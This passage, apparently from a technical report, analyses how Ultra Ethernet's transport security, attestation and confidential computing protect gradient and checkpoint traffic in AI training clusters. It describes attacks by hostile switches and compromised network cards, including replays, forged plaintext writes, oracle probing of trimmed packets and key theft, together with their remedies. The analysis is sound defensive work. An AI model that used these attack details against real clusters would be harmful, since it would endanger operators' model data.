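- It assumes that the cards implement the protocol without errors.
- It does not consider what an attacker could infer from readable headers or from patterns in the encrypted traffic.
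- It does not protect the priority and congestion marks in IP headers.

The standard therefore takes switches out of the trusted computing base for content and leaves each operator to decide how to check the network cards. The assumption about errors also matters for premise 2, because much of the protection against replays comes from detailed rules about packet numbers and connection identifiers. A card could easily have a bug in how it implements these rules that nobody notices in normal use.

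### Secure domains and the key manager

A secure domain is a group of cards that share a secret. Every protected packet carries a 24-bit number that identifies its domain, and switches can read this number. Each card in the domain also has a source identifier, which can be a 32-bit number or its IP address.

An operator would normally create one domain for each training job and remove it when the job ends. Several jobs can share a domain if they don't need protection from one another. TSS doesn't isolate processes within a domain from one another, because any member can compute the others' keys.

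The key manager creates the domain, admits cards, assigns their source identifiers, gives them the secret, and coordinates key changes. To remove a card, it can give every other member a new key or move them to a new domain. Once a card has received its settings, it can immediately send to any member without first exchanging keys with it.

This solves the memory problem that IPsec has in large clusters. A card needs two 32-byte keys per domain (the current one and its replacement) and a few settings, around 100 bytes in total, whether the domain has 64 members or 131,072. With TSS, cards still keep other state for each peer, because the delivery sublayer has to track which packets have arrived on every open connection.

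### Three ways to get a packet's key

The consortium defines three modes for turning the shared secret into the key that encrypts a packet.

| Mode | Key for a packet from card A | What each card stores |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The domain's key itself | The domain's key |
| Cluster | Computed from the domain's key and A's identifier | The domain's key |
| Client-server | Computed from the server's group key and the client's identifier | Server: the group key. Client: only its own keys |

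Every card with TSS must support direct mode and should support the other two. Direct mode is the simplest, but all members of a domain encrypt under the same key. The limit on how many packets a key can safely protect therefore applies to the domain's total traffic. Two senders must also never use the same nonce, so direct mode includes the sender's identifier in the nonce.

In cluster mode, each sender has its own key:

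K_A ‖ M_A = KDF(K, "U1", epoch ‖ rekey ‖ A)

K is the domain's key, KDF is a key derivation function, ‖ joins values end to end, and A is the sender's identifier. The epoch and rekey values change over time. K_A is the key that encrypts A's packets, and M_A is the nonce mask. Card A computes K_A once and uses it for every destination. Card B reads A's identifier from the packet and computes the same key. Neither card stores a key for the other, whereas PSP still requires the sender to store keys.

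Separate keys give each sender its own packet allowance and make it harmless for two senders to use the same nonce. They don't keep members' secrets from one another, because every member can compute every key.

Client-server mode partly separates the clients in a domain. If several training jobs save checkpoints to one storage server, for example, the server holds a group key and computes each client's key from it when needed, much as a PSP receiver does. Each client gets only its own keys, so it cannot read what other clients exchange with the server.

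The specification's example uses the name SDKa for two keys. The server derives the key for packets from client A with the label "U1" and the key for packets to A with the label "U2", so the keys differ. If a key manager took the example literally and gave the client only one key, traffic in one direction would fail.

### A worked key derivation

One of the specification's worked examples is a packet in cluster mode from IPv4 address 192.168.42.1. The derivation function is AES-CMAC, which uses AES to turn a key and a message into a short unpredictable value. The domain's key in the example begins 34448a06, and the packet's 64-bit counter field is 1DC074E500000023 in hexadecimal.

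1. The first 16 bits of the counter field are the epoch: 1DC0, or 7,616.
2. The other 48 bits, 74E500000023, count packets. In the example, the operator has chosen to use the top 16 of these bits as the rekey value, 74E5. This value changes after every 2³² packets, and the sender's key changes with it.
3. The sender's address is C0A82A01 in hexadecimal.
4. Joining the three, with the rekey value padded to 32 bits, gives 1DC0 000074E5 C0A82A01.
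5. The card puts the label "U1" (5531 in hexadecimal) and a zero byte in front, and the length of the desired output, 352 bits (0160), behind. The result is 5531 00 1DC0000074E5C0A82A01 0160.
6. The card runs AES-CMAC on this string three times, with the numbers 1, 2 and 3 in front of it. Two of the 128-bit results form the 256-bit encryption key, which begins 151b4ddb. The third supplies the 96-bit mask, a7c6992c26b0bd5dd5c20e0c.

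The string and the one-byte number in front of it total 16 bytes, the size of one AES block. The derivation is therefore short enough for a card to repeat for arriving packets. Chip designers can buy ready-made circuits for it, such as Rambus' *Multi-channel Ultra Ethernet TSS Transform Engine (UET-TSS-IP-69)*, which handles the whole packet transformation, including the key derivation, at up to 1.6 terabits per second.

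The consortium generated these examples with its reference code, and the correction in version 1.0.2 made the written formula match that code. The byte order matters because two cards that ordered the bytes differently would compute different keys and reject all of each other's packets.

### One packet from card A to card B

Suppose the same sender, card A, writes 4,096 bytes of gradients into card B's memory. In the most protective configuration, the packet has these parts, in order:

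| Part | Can a switch read it? | Does the tag cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| IP and UDP headers | Yes | From the source address on, if configured |
| TSS header, 12 or 16 bytes | Yes | Yes |
| Delivery header, with connection and packet numbers | No | Yes |
| Semantic header, with memory address and access key | No | Yes |
| Gradients | No | Yes |
| Tag, 16 bytes | Yes | |

The TSS header begins with a type field, which marks the packet as protected. A one-bit association number selects one of the domain's two key slots. The next fields are the domain number, an optional source identifier, the 16-bit epoch and the 48-bit packet counter.

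To send the packet, card A does the following:

1. It looks up the domain's settings. If they are missing or invalid, it must drop the packet, and it must never send the data unencrypted instead.
2. It derives its key and mask, or uses the ones it already has.
3. It fills in the TSS header and increases the packet counter.
4. It builds the nonce from its source address, the epoch and the counter, then combines the result with the mask.
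5. It encrypts the packet and appends the tag.

In the worked example, the unmasked nonce is C0A82A01 1DC074E5 00000023. Flipping its bits wherever the mask has a 1 gives the nonce the cipher receives, 676EB32D 3B70C9B8 D5C20E2F. The mask is constant under one key, so different counters always produce different nonces. An attacker who controls a switch can read the counter but does not know the nonce, which makes it harder to prepare one set of guesses and try it against many senders' keys.

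When packets use IPv6 and have no separate source identifier, the source address is too long for the nonce, so network cards use the domain number instead. All senders in the domain then produce the same sequence of nonces. This is safe in cluster mode, where every sender has its own key, but the consortium forbids direct mode for these packets because the nonces would repeat under one key.

An operator sets two offsets, one for how much of the packet the authentication tag covers and one for where encryption starts. The tag must cover every field on which the security depends. In the example, that includes the source address, which goes into both the key and the nonce. The tag can cover the source address because the IP fields that routers rewrite come before it in the header. The encryption offset can leave the delivery header readable for monitoring tools, though the tag still covers it.

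On arrival, card B does the following:

1. It reads the type field to see whether the packet is protected.
2. It uses the domain number and association number to find the shared key, and drops the packet if that key is missing or inactive.
3. It computes A's key from the sender's identifier, the epoch and the counter in the packet.
4. If the operator has enabled the check, it drops packets from epochs that are too old.
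5. It decrypts the packet and checks the tag. If the tag is wrong, it drops the packet and counts the failure.
6. It passes a valid packet up to the delivery sublayer, marked as authenticated.

A hostile switch would have to guess a 128-bit tag to change a gradient, a memory address or a packet number undetected. Premise 2 therefore holds against altered and invented packets, provided that no nonce repeats.

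### Restarts, epochs and new keys

Restarts are the most likely cause of a repeated nonce. A card that restarted with the same domain key and reset its counter to zero would reuse its old nonces, as it would with a manually configured IPsec key.

The epoch prevents this. A restarted card must get a new epoch from the key manager before it sends anything, unless it saved its counter in storage that survives a power failure. The same rule applies to a card that leaves the domain and rejoins without its old counter. The epoch is part of the nonce, so packet 35 in epoch 7,616 and packet 35 in epoch 7,617 use different nonces. In cluster mode, the new epoch also changes the card's key.

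The key manager may keep one epoch for the whole domain or one per card, but the number must always increase while the domain keeps the same key. The protection therefore depends on the key manager's stored epoch values. If an administrator restored the key manager from an old backup, it might issue an epoch that a card had already used. Installing a new domain key after any such recovery would avoid the risk.

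To replace a domain's key, the key manager uses the two key slots:

1. It tells every card to move to the other association number, and supplies the new key or instructions for obtaining it.
2. Each card puts the new key in the free slot and accepts packets under either key.
3. All cards start sending under the new key, with the epoch and counter back at zero. This is safe under a new key.
4. After a transition period, the cards stop accepting the old key.

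If card A starts using the new key before card B has it, B drops A's packets and A has to resend them. A careful key manager would confirm that every card has the new key before any card starts using it.

A switch cannot choose an epoch or a key, but a hostile switch can block messages from the key manager that pass through it. A restarted network card that follows the rules then sends nothing.

### Replays on an open connection

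Unlike IPsec, TSS has no replay window. If a switch saves a packet and sends it again, the tag is still valid and TSS accepts the packet. The consortium leaves it to the layers above to reject repeated packets, so whether premise 2 holds depends on the packet's delivery mode.

The two main modes, reliable ordered delivery (ROD) and reliable unordered delivery (RUD), work over a connection between two cards. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium's *UE Specification 1.0.2* (2026) requires that an operation in either mode appear in memory as if the cards had performed it exactly once. The receiver already has to track which packet numbers it has accepted to recover from losses. If a switch repeats a packet, the receiver finds that it has already accepted that number and does not write the data again. The number is inside the encrypted part of the packet, so the switch can't change it to one the receiver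 still expects.

When RoCEv2 runs over PSP, its packet numbers repeat under one key, so a switch can replay old packets. To prevent this, Ultra Ethernet requires an encrypted connection to close after about 2³¹ packets. At 800 gigabits per second with 4,096-byte packets, a connection reaches that limit in about 88 seconds. But operators can turn the limit off, and a connection that ran for long enough would then be open to the same attack.

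Automatic rekeying wouldn't stop this attack, because the receiver computes the key from the counter in the arriving packet. An old packet contains its old counter, so the receiver computes the old key and finds that the tag is correct. Saved packets become useless only when the domain key is retired or the receiver rejects their epoch as too old.

#### Replaying a closed connection

Ultra Ethernet connections open without a handshake. The first packet can contain data, and the receiver sets up the connection when the packet arrives. When the connection closes, the receiver discards its record of packet numbers. A switch that saved the whole exchange could try to reopen the connection and repeat every write.

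The consortium's defence is to control the packet number at which a connection may start. It offers two methods:

- The receiver picks a random starting number and sends it back. A recorded connection has the wrong number, so the receiver rejects it. Each new connection costs one round trip.
- Each card keeps, for every domain, the lowest starting number it will accept. When a connection closes, the receiver raises this floor above the number at which that connection started. A recorded opening then falls below the floor. The sender normally needs no extra round trip.

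Both methods protect the opening of a connection, but neither alone separates all the packet numbers of a new connection from those of an old one. Suppose a connection started at number 1,000 and carried a million packets. The second method raises the minimum starting number to 1,001, so the next connection between the same cards may start there and reuse the same numbers. If the cards also gave it the same connection identifiers, a saved packet from the old connection could have a valid tag, the right identifiers and a number the receiver was expecting. The receiver would write the old data and treat the genuine packet as the duplicate.

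A card can avoid this by not reusing connection identifiers until the domain key changes, or by starting each new connection beyond the old one's last number. To support the second method, the specification allows the receiver to send the sender a higher starting number. An operator who relies on premise 2 should ask the card's maker which method the card uses. Version 1.0.3 of the specification adds a safety timer to fix a problem that arose when a connection closed and reopened after the loss of an opening packet.

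### The delivery mode without replay protection

A third mode, reliable unordered delivery for idempotent operations (RUDI), saves memory by keeping no record at the receiver. An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once, as with writing the number 5 into a memory cell. RUDI therefore passes on every copy of a packet, and the sender keeps resending until it gets a response.

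But repeating a write is harmless only if nothing else has changed that memory location since the first write. That is a reasonable assumption when an accidental repeat arrives microseconds later, but not when a malicious switch chooses when to send the copy.

A switch can exploit the fact that training software performs the same exchange at every step and can reuse the same memory buffers. In one method the specification describes for communication libraries, the receiver announces a reused buffer's address, the sender writes the data there, and another small write signals that the data are complete. Suppose card A writes part of a gradient into a buffer on machine B at step 1,000, and the switch saves the packet. At step 1,001, A writes new values to the same buffer, and the switch sends the saved packet after they have passed. If the domain key and the memory access key are still the same,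 B's card accepts the old values and writes them over the new ones. The accelerator then uses the wrong numbers if it hasn't read the buffer yet.

The harm from a replay depends on what the buffer contains. Gradients from one step earlier often resemble the current ones, so replaying them once would probably do little, but an attacker could repeat the replay for weeks. In the second half of a ring all-reduce, a replay could give some machines different sums from others, and their copies of the model would diverge. If a replay overwrote a new piece of a checkpoint with an old one, the saved model would combine data from two points in training.

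The consortium lists three remedies. An application can add its own nonce to the data, an operator can change keys more often to shorten the time in which a saved packet can be replayed, or the operator can disable RUDI. The first is awkward for direct memory writes, because the data land in memory before the application can check them. The application would have to verify each buffer after the exchange and before using it, which loses some of the time that RDMA saves. Frequent key changes reduce the risk without removing it. To stop replays from the previous step, the key manager would have to change the domain key or the epoch at every step, on every card.

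The simplest remedy is to disable RUDI, though most AI clusters should not need to. Ultra Ethernet defines three feature sets, called profiles: AI Base, AI Full and HPC (high-performance computing). Cards running either AI profile use only ROD and RUD for reliable traffic. Under the HPC profile, reads and writes that don't need ordering may use either RUD or RUDI, depending on the vendor's policy. An operator with HPC cards should check that policy before relying on premise 2.

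The protocol also has an unreliable mode for single messages that the cards never resend. This mode provides no replay protection either, so the application has to detect repeated messages itself or rely on the receiver to reject old epochs.

### Unprotected packets

TSS does not discard a packet just because it is unencrypted, since protected and unprotected traffic can share a card. If the type field shows the packet is unprotected, TSS passes it up unchanged, leaves it marked as unauthenticated, and counts it. A hostile switch can exploit this without breaking any cipher by sending its own plaintext packet, containing a memory write, to a machine whose job uses encryption.

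The upper layers have to reject a plaintext write to a protected job. When a job starts, privileged software on the machine binds the job's address to a secure domain. The semantic sublayer checks each arriving operation against this binding, and the network card counts the ones that fail. A plaintext write belongs to no domain, so it must fail the check. Without this check, an attacker would still need the right job number, process number and memory key, which are hidden in normal traffic. But job and process numbers may be easy to guess, so they should not be treated as secrets.

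The delivery sublayer needs a similar rule because it acts on some packets, such as acknowledgements, that never reach the semantic check. Suppose a switch drops one of A's data packets and sends A a forged plaintext acknowledgement for it. If A's card accepted the forgery on a protected connection, A would treat the write as complete although the data never arrived. A connection in a secure domain must therefore ignore every unauthenticated packet that could change which data the card records as delivered.

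Before trusting the network, an operator can test whether the network cards reject plaintext packets. A technician can inject plaintext writes and acknowledgements at a switch port, aim them at a protected test job, and confirm that memory doesn't change and the right error counters increase. The test is worth doing because a card that wrongly accepted these packets would still work in normal operation.

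### Trimmed packets

When a switch's buffers fill up, it normally drops packets, and the endpoints take some time to detect the loss. Ultra Ethernet offers an alternative called packet trimming, in which the switch cuts off most of the data and forwards the beginning of the packet at higher priority, so the receiver can quickly identify which packet to request again.

Trimming removes the authentication tag at the end of the packet, so the receiver can't authenticate what is left. It can still decrypt the beginning, because AES-GCM encrypts each block separately. Normally a receiver should not act on decrypted data before checking the tag, but the consortium makes an exception for trimmed packets. A card may use their headers to manage congestion and detect losses, but not to open a connection, write to memory or treat data as delivered.

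A hostile switch can exploit the exception by trimming a genuine packet and flipping bits in its encrypted packet number. The receiver then decrypts a different number and may ask the sender to resend the wrong packet. If that packet has already arrived, the receiver recognises the new copy as a duplicate; otherwise, it receives genuine data with a valid tag. Either way, memory stays correct, and the attack only wastes time and bandwidth.

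The consortium also warns of an oracle attack, in which someone alters encrypted packets and learns from how the receiver reacts. A switch might learn something about the hidden connection and packet numbers by changing bits in a trimmed header and watching whether a reply comes back. This does not reveal gradients, because trimming removes the data from the packet. But trimmed packets don't count as authentication failures, so the switch could make many attempts without raising that alarm. Trimming is optional, and a card may drop encrypted packets that arrive trimmed, so an operator who finds the risk unacceptable can avoid it by giving up the faster loss signal that trimming provides.

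## Who holds the keys, and what must be attested instead

The Ultra Ethernet Consortium (2025) acknowledges that its protocol cannot defend against an attacker inside the trusted part of a network card. Premise 3, that the endpoints holding the keys are trustworthy, must therefore be true of every card in a job.

Most of this trust is needed even without encryption, because accelerators and network cards handle the model's data in plaintext either way, and a hijacked one could leak it. Encryption removes the switches from the trusted computing base (TCB) for content and adds the key manager. It also changes how much an attacker gains from a single card, because a key shared by thousands of cards decrypts all of their traffic.

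### Three places to encrypt

The network card, the accelerator, or software on the server's processor can encrypt traffic between servers. Software encryption makes most sense inside a confidential virtual machine. The processor encrypts that machine's memory so that the server's administrator and the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) cannot read it.

The table shows which components are in the TCB for content in each design. The network card column assumes the server runs without confidential computing.

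| Component | Network card encrypts | Accelerator encrypts | Confidential virtual machine encrypts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethernet switches | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| Network card | Inside | Outside | Outside |
| PCIe path between accelerator and card | Inside | Outside | Outside |
| Host operating system and hypervisor | Inside | Outside | Outside |
| Server's processor | Inside | Outside | Inside |
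| Accelerator | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| Key manager | Inside | Inside | Inside |

The accelerator must always be trusted because it has to compute on plaintext. If the network card does the encryption, the host operating system must be trusted too, because it can read the accelerator's memory and its privileged driver assigns the job numbers and security settings that Ultra Ethernet relies on.

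The consortium requires a card to store keys and do cryptography only in its trusted part, which the maker must separate from everything users can program. This separation matters most for cards with their own processors (DPUs), which can run a full operating system. If software on those processors could read the keys, the operator would have replaced one complex network device in the TCB with another. The consortium also encourages makers to defend against power analysis, in which an attacker works out a key from a chip's power consumption, and to have independent laboratories test the cryptographic hardware.

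### Between the accelerator and the card

In most large training clusters, the network card reads and writes the accelerator's memory directly. NVIDIA calls this GPUDirect RDMA, a direct path between the GPU and another device over PCIe, the standard connection between components in a server (NVIDIA, 2025). According to NVIDIA's *Platform Software and Configuration*, a 16-lane PCIe link joins each Blackwell GPU to its ConnectX-8 card. Gradients cross that link in plaintext, and the card encrypts them only as it sends them to the network.

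An attacker who controls only Ethernet switches can't read the PCIe link, but other attackers can. Nertney and Mandakolathur note that PCIe analysers, which engineers plug in between two components to record the traffic, are common in the industry. Most servers also have a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer with its own network connection that gives technicians full remote control of the machine. If the management network runs through hijacked switches, the attacker may be able to reach these controllers and use them to attack the servers.

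PCIe switches are another possible weak point. In NVIDIA's HGX B300 and GB300 systems, the ConnectX-8 card contains the PCIe switch that connects the GPUs to the network and carries some of the traffic between GPUs. This removes a separate chip from the path, but someone who hijacks the card might also reach data that was never meant to leave the server.

Two standards are meant to protect this stretch. Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) encrypts and authenticates PCIe traffic between two devices, which defeats the analyser. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) lets a confidential virtual machine admit a device into its protected environment:

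1. The virtual machine requests the device's signed attestation report and checks it.
2. The device locks its configuration, so the hypervisor can no longer change the device without stopping it.
3. The virtual machine checks the locked configuration and allows the device to access its private memory.

For direct RDMA, the virtual machine has to admit both the accelerator and the network card to its TCB. Any PCIe switch between protected devices also has to forward IDE traffic without decrypting it, which Nertney and Mandakolathur call "IDE flow through". A PCIe switch is in the TCB only if it decrypts the traffic, the same distinction that separates MACsec from IPsec on the network. Even with both standards, the network card stays in the TCB because it decrypts what arrives over PCIe before encrypting it again for the network.

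### Confidential mode and RDMA in late 2026

On NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, operators have to choose between confidential mode and GPUDirect RDMA. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Operations Guide* (2025) lists GPUDirect RDMA as unsupported. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) still describes it as blocked on the B200 servers tested.

In confidential mode, data sent between GPUs in two servers has to pass through both servers' processors. The sending GPU encrypts the data and puts it in a bounce buffer, an area of ordinary memory that both the GPU and the virtual machine can access. The virtual machine decrypts the data and encrypts it again for the network, and the receiving server reverses these steps. Each gradient goes through three encryptions and three decryptions, and the network card handles only ciphertext.

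The software design in the table has a small TCB but is slow. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 gigabytes per second between the processor and each GPU in confidential mode, a tenth of what an 800-gigabit network card can carry. Adding processor threads doesn't help, because the current software encrypts each GPU's traffic on a single core.

Asad and Grunseid expect TDISP to make direct RDMA possible if both the GPU and the network card support it, but they write that the necessary hardware and driver support was not yet shipping for their system. NVIDIA's August 2025 white paper also describes encryption without bounce buffers on Blackwell as a future option.

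Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, is in full production, and NVIDIA says its confidential computing covers the whole rack. In CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*, an NVIDIA executive describes the protected area as the processors, the GPUs and the NVLink domain. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* (2026) adds that every bus in the rack is encrypted. For traffic between racks, TechEDT's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* describes end-to-end network encryption at up to 800 gigabits per second, but as a feature of NVIDIA's DOCA networking software rather than of the rack's confidential computing.

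NVIDIA does not say in these descriptions whether a network card can read a Rubin GPU's memory directly while the GPU is in confidential mode. An operator who needs this access for a job spanning several racks should ask NVIDIA and test it before buying.

For a large training job on Blackwell, the practical choice is therefore to encrypt in the network card and leave confidential mode off. This is reasonable for a company that owns its data centre and mainly fears hijacked switches. It gives much less protection to a company that rents servers from a provider it doesn't trust, because the provider's software can read the GPUs' memory.

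### Encryption on the accelerator: Graphcore's ITX

Graphcore, a British chip company, and Microsoft built an accelerator that encrypts its own traffic. *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (Vaswani, Volos et al., 2022) first described the design, called IPU Trusted Extensions (ITX), and *Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator* (Vaswani, Volos et al., 2023) gave a fuller account. The chip, which dates from 2020, has AES-GCM engines between its PCIe connection and its internal network, so data exist in plaintext only inside the chip. The additions took up less than 1% of the chip and slowed training by less than 5%.

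The owners of the model and the data encrypt everything before uploading it to the server. The accelerator then erases its memory, locks the host out, and issues a signed report on its configuration and the job. After checking the report, the owners send their keys to a security chip on the accelerator's board, and the chip loads the keys into the encryption engines. The owners can then go offline while the job runs.

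The host computer only moves ciphertext and needs no confidential computing of its own. Checkpoints also leave the accelerator encrypted, so they would stay secret on any network they crossed on the way to storage.

A host that can't read the data might still rearrange it, for example by replacing new encrypted blocks with old ones. ITX prevents this by giving each block a nonce computed from the data stream and the block's position in it. The program on the accelerator rejects any block that doesn't have the expected nonce. The same check would catch a block that a hostile switch delivered to the wrong place.

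Besides the accelerator chip, the design requires trust in the compiler that turns the training code into a program, the separate security chip, and the links between accelerators, which the prototype did not encrypt. ITX shows that encryption on the accelerator can add little overhead, but because those links would carry the gradients, it does not show that encryption works for exchanges between servers. Its encryption engines matched the speed of a 32-gigabyte-per-second PCIe connection, about a third of the speed of today's network cards. Vaswani and colleagues write that later chips could include encryption engines for the links.

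### Releasing keys to 1,000 servers

If the endpoints have to be trustworthy, the key manager should check them before giving them keys. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes this procedure for the keys that decrypt a stored model. The same steps would work for a network key, although that architecture excludes network connections between applications, and the Ultra Ethernet Consortium leaves both attestation and key distribution to each operator.

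Suppose a training job uses 1,000 servers, each with two processors, eight GPUs and eight network cards, and all the cards form one Ultra Ethernet secure domain:

1. The operator gives the key manager the identities of the devices in the job and a list of approved firmware and software fingerprints. The key manager creates the domain and a random 256-bit key.
2. Each server starts the job's software. A small program in it, the attestation agent, contacts the key manager, which answers with a fresh random number. Including this number in the reports prevents an attacker from submitting old ones.
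3. The agent collects signed reports from the processors, GPUs and network cards. Each card also generates a new key pair and puts the public half in its report.
4. The key manager passes the reports to a verification service, which checks the signatures against the manufacturers' certificates and compares the fingerprints with the approved list. For GPUs, the service may pass the evidence on to NVIDIA's own attestation service.
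5. If everything matches, the agent receives a token and uses it to request the key.
6. The key manager encrypts the domain key separately for each card, using the public key from that card's report, and adds the card's identifier and epoch number.
7. Once all 8,000 cards have the key, the job starts. A server that failed the check gets no key, and the operator replaces it with a spare.

The public key in the report prevents a relay attack. Without it, an attacker could forward a genuine report from a healthy server, pass the check, and receive the secret on a different machine. ITX has the same safeguard. In NVIDIA's version, the secret goes to software inside the virtual machine. For Ultra Ethernet, it should go straight to the card, because the consortium does not allow key material outside the card's trusted part.

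A server with Blackwell GPUs can't produce all of these reports in this form when confidential mode is off. A Trusted Platform Module can measure the host's operating system instead, as it does on a switch, but the operator then has to trust that whole operating system.

NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up. An attacker who takes over a card on the second day of a three-month run would keep the key unless something triggered another check. In Ultra Ethernet, the key manager can require a fresh attestation report when a restarted card needs a new epoch number, and again when the operator replaces the domain key and every card needs the new one. These checks would catch modified firmware, but they could miss an attacker who is active only in the card's memory.

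Untampered devices will also fail attestation. If a technician installs a replacement card whose firmware isn't on the approved list, its server can't join the job. If one device in 1,000 had this problem, about 18 of the job's 18,000 devices would fail at every start. Operators would be tempted to approve unknown firmware automatically to get the job running, which would defeat the purpose of the check.

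### How many devices to check

This job needs 384 switches, or 48 per plane, in the eight-plane network that Araujo and colleagues describe. In each plane, 8,000 card ports need 32 first-tier switches, each with 256 ports facing the cards. Those switches together have 8,192 links to the second tier, which needs 16 switches with 512 ports each. The table compares this network with the largest that two tiers can support.

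| Devices to attest | 1,000 servers | 16,384 servers |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 8,000 | 131,072 |
| Network cards | 8,000 | 131,072 |
| Processors | 2,000 | 32,768 |
| All endpoint devices | 18,000 | 294,912 |
| Ethernet switches | 384 | 6,144 |
| Increase if the operator also attests the switches | 2.1% | 2.1% |

An operator who attests the endpoints saves very little by leaving out the switches. The saving is somewhat larger than 2% in practice, because switches have different manufacturers, their own attestation software and their own lists of approved fingerprints. But those lists are short when all the switches run one of three operating systems, as in Araujo and colleagues' clusters.

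The comparison changes if an operator doesn't attest the servers, because the 384 switches would then be the only devices to attest, and encryption would avoid that work. But premise 3 would depend on ordinary server security, and an attacker who can hijack a switch may well be able to hijack an unattested server too.

Newer racks may need fewer separate checks. Converge Digest's *NVLink 6 Becomes the Backbone of Rubin Rack-Scale AI Architecture* lists 36 processors, 72 GPUs and 18 DPUs in each Vera Rubin rack. If NVIDIA attests the processors, GPUs and NVLink switches as a single system, as its engineers plan, an operator could request one report for most of these devices. That report would still have to cover every device in the system, and the verifier would still need an approved fingerprint for each type.

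### What one compromised card exposes

Suppose an attacker uses a firmware bug to extract the domain key from one of the job's 8,000 cards, and also controls a switch. In Ultra Ethernet's cluster mode, the attacker can read the sender's identifier in any packet's header, compute that sender's key from the domain key, and decrypt the packet. This works for all traffic through the switch, including packets the attacker has recorded since the operator last changed the domain key.

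The attacker can also impersonate any member. The decrypted headers contain the memory addresses, access keys, and connection and packet numbers needed to forge a write in another card's name. The forged packet has a valid tag, so the receiving card accepts it and then discards the genuine packet as a duplicate, and no authentication counter rises. One bad card therefore makes premises 1 and 2 fail for the whole domain, even though the cipher and the protocol work as designed.

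Separate keys for each pair of cards, as in IPsec, limit the damage from stolen keys. If all 8,000 cards exchanged data equally, a thief with one card's keys could read about one four-thousandth of the traffic. That traffic would probably reveal only part of the model, since each accelerator in a large run holds only some of the weights. With the shared key, the thief can collect the other parts too.

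A large domain is also more likely to contain a compromised card. If each card independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being compromised during the job, the chance of at least one compromise among 8,000 would be 1 − 0.9999⁸⁰⁰⁰, or about 55%. Real compromises aren't independent, because the cards usually run the same firmware. An attacker who finds one bug could probably exploit it on every card, and separate keys would then help much less.

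An operator can limit the exposure in several ways:

- Give each job its own domain. SPCL (2025), a research group at ETH Zurich, lists "cluster-wide keying" among Ultra Ethernet's built-in features, but a single key for a whole shared cluster would let one customer's compromised card unlock another customer's traffic.
- Put checkpoint traffic in a separate domain in client-server mode, so that an attacker who breaks into one card cannot read the parts of the model that other cards save.
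- Change the domain key often. With a daily change, a stolen key unlocks at most a day of recorded traffic. The key manager must send each new key through the card's individual encrypted channel. If it encrypted the new key under the old one, the thief could read both.

Excluding a compromised card, by giving the other 7,999 a new key, protects future traffic only.

The key manager is a more valuable target than any card. It holds every domain's key and controls who can join, so an attacker who added a fingerprint to the approved list could obtain keys without breaking anything. But it can run on a few machines, so it is practical to attest them strictly, keep the keys in dedicated security hardware, and require two people to approve any change to the list.

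The TCB also includes the manufacturers. Vaswani and colleagues acknowledge that users of ITX have to trust the chip's designers, the service that issues certificates, and whoever publishes the list of good firmware. They reduced this dependence by having each device generate its own root secret, which even the manufacturer doesn't know.

### Key agreement and recorded traffic

The domain key reaches the cards over a network, and the attacker may record that exchange. ITX protects its keys with elliptic-curve Diffie–Hellman, as much of today's encrypted communication does. Each side sends a value computed from a secret number, and both can then calculate the same shared key. An eavesdropper with an ordinary computer can't work out the secret numbers from these values, but one with a large quantum computer could.

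No quantum computer can break the key exchange yet, but an attacker could record the traffic now and wait for one that can. That computer could recover the domain key from the recorded exchange, and the key would decrypt every recorded packet encrypted under it. Using a new key pair for each exchange doesn't help, because the recording contains every pair's public value. The bulk encryption is much safer, since the best known general quantum attack on AES-256 would take around 2¹²⁸ steps.

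The attacker needs a recording of the key exchange as well as the training traffic. The key manager's messages may travel over the frontend network, which a hijacked backend switch can't observe. But some operators build the frontend and backend as one physical network, so an operator shouldn't count on this separation.

The remedy is a post-quantum key exchange, one that quantum computers are not known to break. The US standard is ML-KEM. Each card sends the key manager an ML-KEM public key, and the key manager uses it to create a random secret and a ciphertext from which only that card can recover the secret. Most designs combine this with Diffie–Hellman by feeding both secrets into a key derivation function, so an attacker has to break both methods.

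The extra traffic is negligible with a group key. The middle-strength version of ML-KEM adds about 2.3 kilobytes per exchange, or 18 megabytes for 8,000 cards with one exchange each. Separate keys for every pair of cards would need almost 32 million exchanges. Today's model weights may be worth little by the time anyone builds a suitable quantum computer, but the protection adds so little traffic that an operator hardly needs to decide whether they will be.

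Attestation signatures are less urgent, because a future quantum computer could forge new signatures but could not use a recording to pass a check made years earlier. Manufacturers build signing keys into the hardware, however, so chips that stay in service long enough will need a post-quantum replacement for those keys.

ML-KEM relies on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Nobody has proved that these problems are hard, so a better algorithm could weaken ML-KEM. In March 2025 the US standards agency NIST chose a backup, HQC, which relies on error-correcting codes instead of lattices.

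An operator who wants more protection can add a third secret from HQC or from Classic McEliece, an older method that also avoids lattices. Classic McEliece's public keys are a quarter of a megabyte or larger, which is awkward for websites but not for a training cluster, where each card sends only one per key exchange.

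## What the encryption costs

Exchanging keys adds only a few kilobytes per card, but the cards also have to encrypt and decrypt every packet throughout the training run. Premise 4 is that the operator can bear this overhead, which consists of the bytes that encryption adds to each packet, the hardware that runs the cipher, the extra delay, and the work of replacing keys.

### Bytes on the wire

MACsec, IPsec, PSP and Ultra Ethernet all put a header before the encrypted data and a 16-byte tag after it. The table shows how many bytes each standard adds and how large that is relative to a large and a small payload. The first three rows are for the RoCEv2 packet described earlier.

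| Protocol | Header | Tag and padding | Total added | Share of 4,096 bytes | Share of 256 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACsec | 8 or 16 | 16 | 24 or 32 | 0.6% or 0.8% | 9.4% or 12.5% |
| IPsec, transport mode | 16 | 20 | 36 | 0.9% | 14.1% |
| PSP | 24 | 16 | 40 | 1.0% | 15.6% |
| Ultra Ethernet | 12 or 16 | 16 | 28 or 32 | 0.7% or 0.8% | 10.9% or 12.5% |

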